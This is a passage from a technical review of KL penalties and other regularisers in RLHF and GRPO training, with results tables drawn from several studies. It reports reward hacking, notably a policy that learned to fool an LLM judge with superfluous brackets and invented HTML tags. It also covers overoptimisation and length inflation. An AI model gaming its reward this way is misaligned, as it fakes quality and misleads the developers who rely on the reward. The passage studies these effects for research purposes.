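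These figures come from picking the best of up to 8,192 answers, or from reweighting the reference model's answers with the formula for the optimal policy, without training any policies. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence from the reference model of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. PPO diverges far more for a similar gain, so a developer can't use these figures to set a KL target for PPO.

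*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the path a policy takes away from its starting point matters as well as the distance. The researchers trained summarisers with GRPO and regularly replaced the reference model with the current policy. A larger reward model scored the summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under a fixed reference model and a carefully tuned coefficient. Two of the other three models also improved, and the fourth stayed about the same.

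Ackermann and colleagues got better results by replacing the reference model than by keeping it fixed and lowering the penalty coefficient to any value they tried, even though in theory replacement only weakens the penalty. They attribute the difference to the period after the reward levels off, when the policy settles where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate there. Gao and colleagues' single curve therefore describes one way of training, and other ways can do better.

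### Experiments that point both ways

Singhal and colleagues raised the KL coefficient in their PPO experiments from 0.04 to 0.12. The table shows average lengths in tokens and win rates against the policy trained with 0.04.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, supervised model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length, coefficient 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Length, coefficient 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
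| Win rate, supervised model | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Win rate, coefficient 0.12 | 45% | 45% | 43% |

The stronger penalty prevented most of the growth in length on WebGPT but almost none on the other two datasets. On all three, the policy lost more than half of its advantage over the supervised model. The simulated annotators' preference for long answers could explain some of the loss on WebGPT, but not the loss on RLCD, where the answers were slightly longer. Training did not converge with coefficients above 0.12.

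Removing the penalty was also harmful when the reward depended only on length. On RLCD, answers grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate against the supervised model fell from 64% to 51%. On WebGPT, answers grew from 118 to 167 tokens and the win rate fell from 56% to 53%. Results on Stack hardly changed.

Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO on Gemma2-2B lowered the reward model's score but increased the win rate.

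The experiments in *ODIN* agree with those of Singhal and colleagues. A larger coefficient prevented excessive length, but the win score fell as the policy came closer to the supervised model. With the rewards also clipped, the coefficient made little difference among policies whose answers were about as long as the supervised model's. Tightening the clipping of PPO's updates raised the Pareto front by about 2.5 points.

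Most of these differences make sense if the runs ended on different sides of the peak. Singhal and colleagues' policy still beat the supervised model at 0.04, so it had probably not gone far past its best point, and a stronger penalty gave up real improvement. Fu and colleagues' unmodified reward took the policy well past the peak. After one epoch with their default coefficient of 0.005, the policy lost nearly every comparison with its starting point, so a stronger penalty was unlikely to do harm. The coefficients can't be compared because the reward scales differed.

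The constraint strength at which helpfulness peaks depends largely on how accurate the reward is. A reward for length alone does not encourage coherent text, so only the penalty keeps the output readable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an Nvidia report on training reasoning models, describes RLHF with more accurate rewards. A KL coefficient of 0.001 made training steadier with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. With a 72-billion-parameter one, training worked as well or slightly better without the penalty and other stabilising measures.

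Longer training moves a policy further along the curve, which is why a coefficient that looks safe after one epoch can fail after two.

When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started out better and gained less from training, but both performed best at almost the same KL divergence. A developer with a good reference model therefore loses less by staying close to it, but can't safely move further from it.

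### Choosing a coefficient, a stopping point or a target

If the penalty works like early stopping, a developer could train without it and keep the best checkpoint. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, suggest that early stopping isn't always enough. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and tuned the strength of each method separately for each model size. The table gives win rates against reference answers.

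| | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Even with early stopping, the KL penalty added 4 to 9 points. Gao and colleagues may have seen no such benefit because they used PPO, whose clipping already slows the policy's movement. They noted that clipping seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than an explicit KL penalty did. Ackermann and colleagues updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping had no effect.

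Gradient regularisation, the last row, needs no reference model. It subtracts γ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the penalty's strength. This favours policies whose reward doesn't change sharply when the weights change slightly. The method was most useful with inaccurate reward models.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could steer a policy towards a region where the reward is flat but wrong. A mild, steady preference for longer answers might create such a region, though this is a guess. The win rates are not length-controlled, so we can't tell from them whether this happens.

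Early stopping requires frequent measurements of quality that are independent of the reward. With Preference as Reward, the developer can instead treat a plateau in the training reward as a signal to stop. A KL penalty needs less supervision during the run, but the developer can't tell in advance how far the policy will drift from the reference model under a given coefficient.

Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive coefficient directly holds that distance to a target. The right target depends on the reward model, and Aouad and colleagues' law describes only how the target should grow with the data. Unlike Park and colleagues' length term, none of the three controls length specifically.

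Even the same coefficient can impose different constraints in different programs. The exact KL divergence is too expensive to compute, so programs estimate it from the tokens the policy has sampled. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates:

- K1 is log(π / π_ref), the difference in log-probability.
- K3 is s − 1 − log s, where s = π_ref / π. It varies less from sample to sample.

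Both estimators give the right divergence on average, but training uses the gradient, which depends on where the estimate goes. Subtracting K1 from the reward, as in classic PPO training, gives the correct gradient, but adding K1 directly to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty has no effect on average, whatever its coefficient.

GRPO usually adds K3 to the loss. On average, its gradient penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π) at each token, instead of the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref). Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.1% and the policy raises it to 50%. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is then 2.8 nats, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is only 0.7. GRPO's penalty can therefore be much weaker when the policy favours a word that the reference model hardly ever used.

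The two orders give similar results while the policy stays close to the reference model. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, with K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss. Subtracting K1 from the reward was stable and produced better models, including on tasks outside the training data. K3 in the loss was also stable, K1 in the loss could be unstable, and K3 in the reward made training collapse.

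### Why training on checkable answers often drops the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on the GSM8K mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that checks the final answer and its format. The other came from a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded whether the response was correct. The table gives the share of test problems solved after training.

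| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from a rule, the KL penalty did not help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. When the reward came from a judge, the larger model collapsed without the penalty. The 0.5B policy learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The problems and models were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how easily the policy could exploit the reward.

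Stopping training early has little benefit when a rule checks answers correctly. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics without a reference-model penalty. On MATH500, the final Qwen checkpoint solved 66.9% of problems and the early-stopped one 66.8%, while both Llama checkpoints solved 51.5%. When they added a penalty, smaller coefficients gave higher and steadier accuracy. Their reference was a sharpened version of the original model, which gives more probability to the answers the original already favored, so an ordinary reference model might have lowered accuracy less.

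Other experiments support this to varying degrees. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training on mathematics but substantially lowered accuracy. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made relatively little difference to a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when every answer earns a reward of either 1 or 0, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, in their original proportions, as β approaches zero. If the reference model is right 30% of the time, the KL divergence of this policy from the reference model is log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be about 0.05, while average reward would rise by 0.7. A coefficient of this size should hardly affect the best policy, so the lower accuracy in practice probably comes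 from slower learning.

Setting β to zero removes the only term that distinguishes a short proof from the same proof with ten pages of unnecessary rechecking, so every policy that always answers correctly scores equally well, however long its answers are. Developers who drop this penalty often add something else to control length.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) describes five runs that trained a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model on several kinds of task without a KL penalty. The researchers clipped the importance weights, which correct for differences between the current policy and the one that generated the answers. They also trained only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter), which limits how much the model can change.

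Three of the five runs shaped the reward. In one, an answer that scored no better than its group's average lost reward if it ran past 32,768 tokens. The penalty reached its maximum of 0.25 after another 16,384 tokens, so such an answer lost 0.125 at 40,960 tokens. Late in that run, the researchers added a small reward term based on an answer's length relative to its group.

Not all developers drop the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and OLMo dropped it for rule-based rewards, while those of Kimi kept it for stability. Shah and colleagues found that it can help when training is asynchronous, meaning that the policy learns from an older version's answers. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), an academic study of mathematics and code, still used a penalty coefficient of 0.04 against the frozen starting model in November 2026.

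Rule-based rewards can fail too. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without regularisation on harder mathematics problems, accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% after 250 steps to 87.9% after 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. Such a shift can occur without showing in the average reward.

### Current practice for open-ended chat

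Chat training still depends on reward models and judges, and the KL penalty remains common there, usually with a small coefficient. The InstructGPT paper recommended 0.01 to 0.02. Fu and colleagues used 0.005 by default, and the chat experiments with GR³ used 0.001, as did *Nemotron-Cascade* with its smaller reward model. Because the reward scales differ, these figures don't show that developers have loosened the constraint over time.

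Developers now often control length separately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another Nvidia report, describes RLHF with a reward model that compares answers in pairs. With the basic reward, the policy's output grew rapidly, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The developers don't regard this as reward hacking because the reward model wasn't given the reasoning, but chat prompts seldom need so much of it.

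The developers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and adjusted each reward according to the response's length relative to the others. The adjustments average zero within the group, and the developers used separate coefficients for the reasoning and the answer. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can earn an additional bonus only if the response is also high quality, so that the policy doesn't learn to sacrifice quality for brevity.

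With a suitable reward, RLHF can itself make a model more concise. *Nemotron-Cascade* applies RLHF before reinforcement learning on mathematics and code because RLHF reduced verbosity and repetition, which left the model more room to reason within a limit such as 64,000 tokens.
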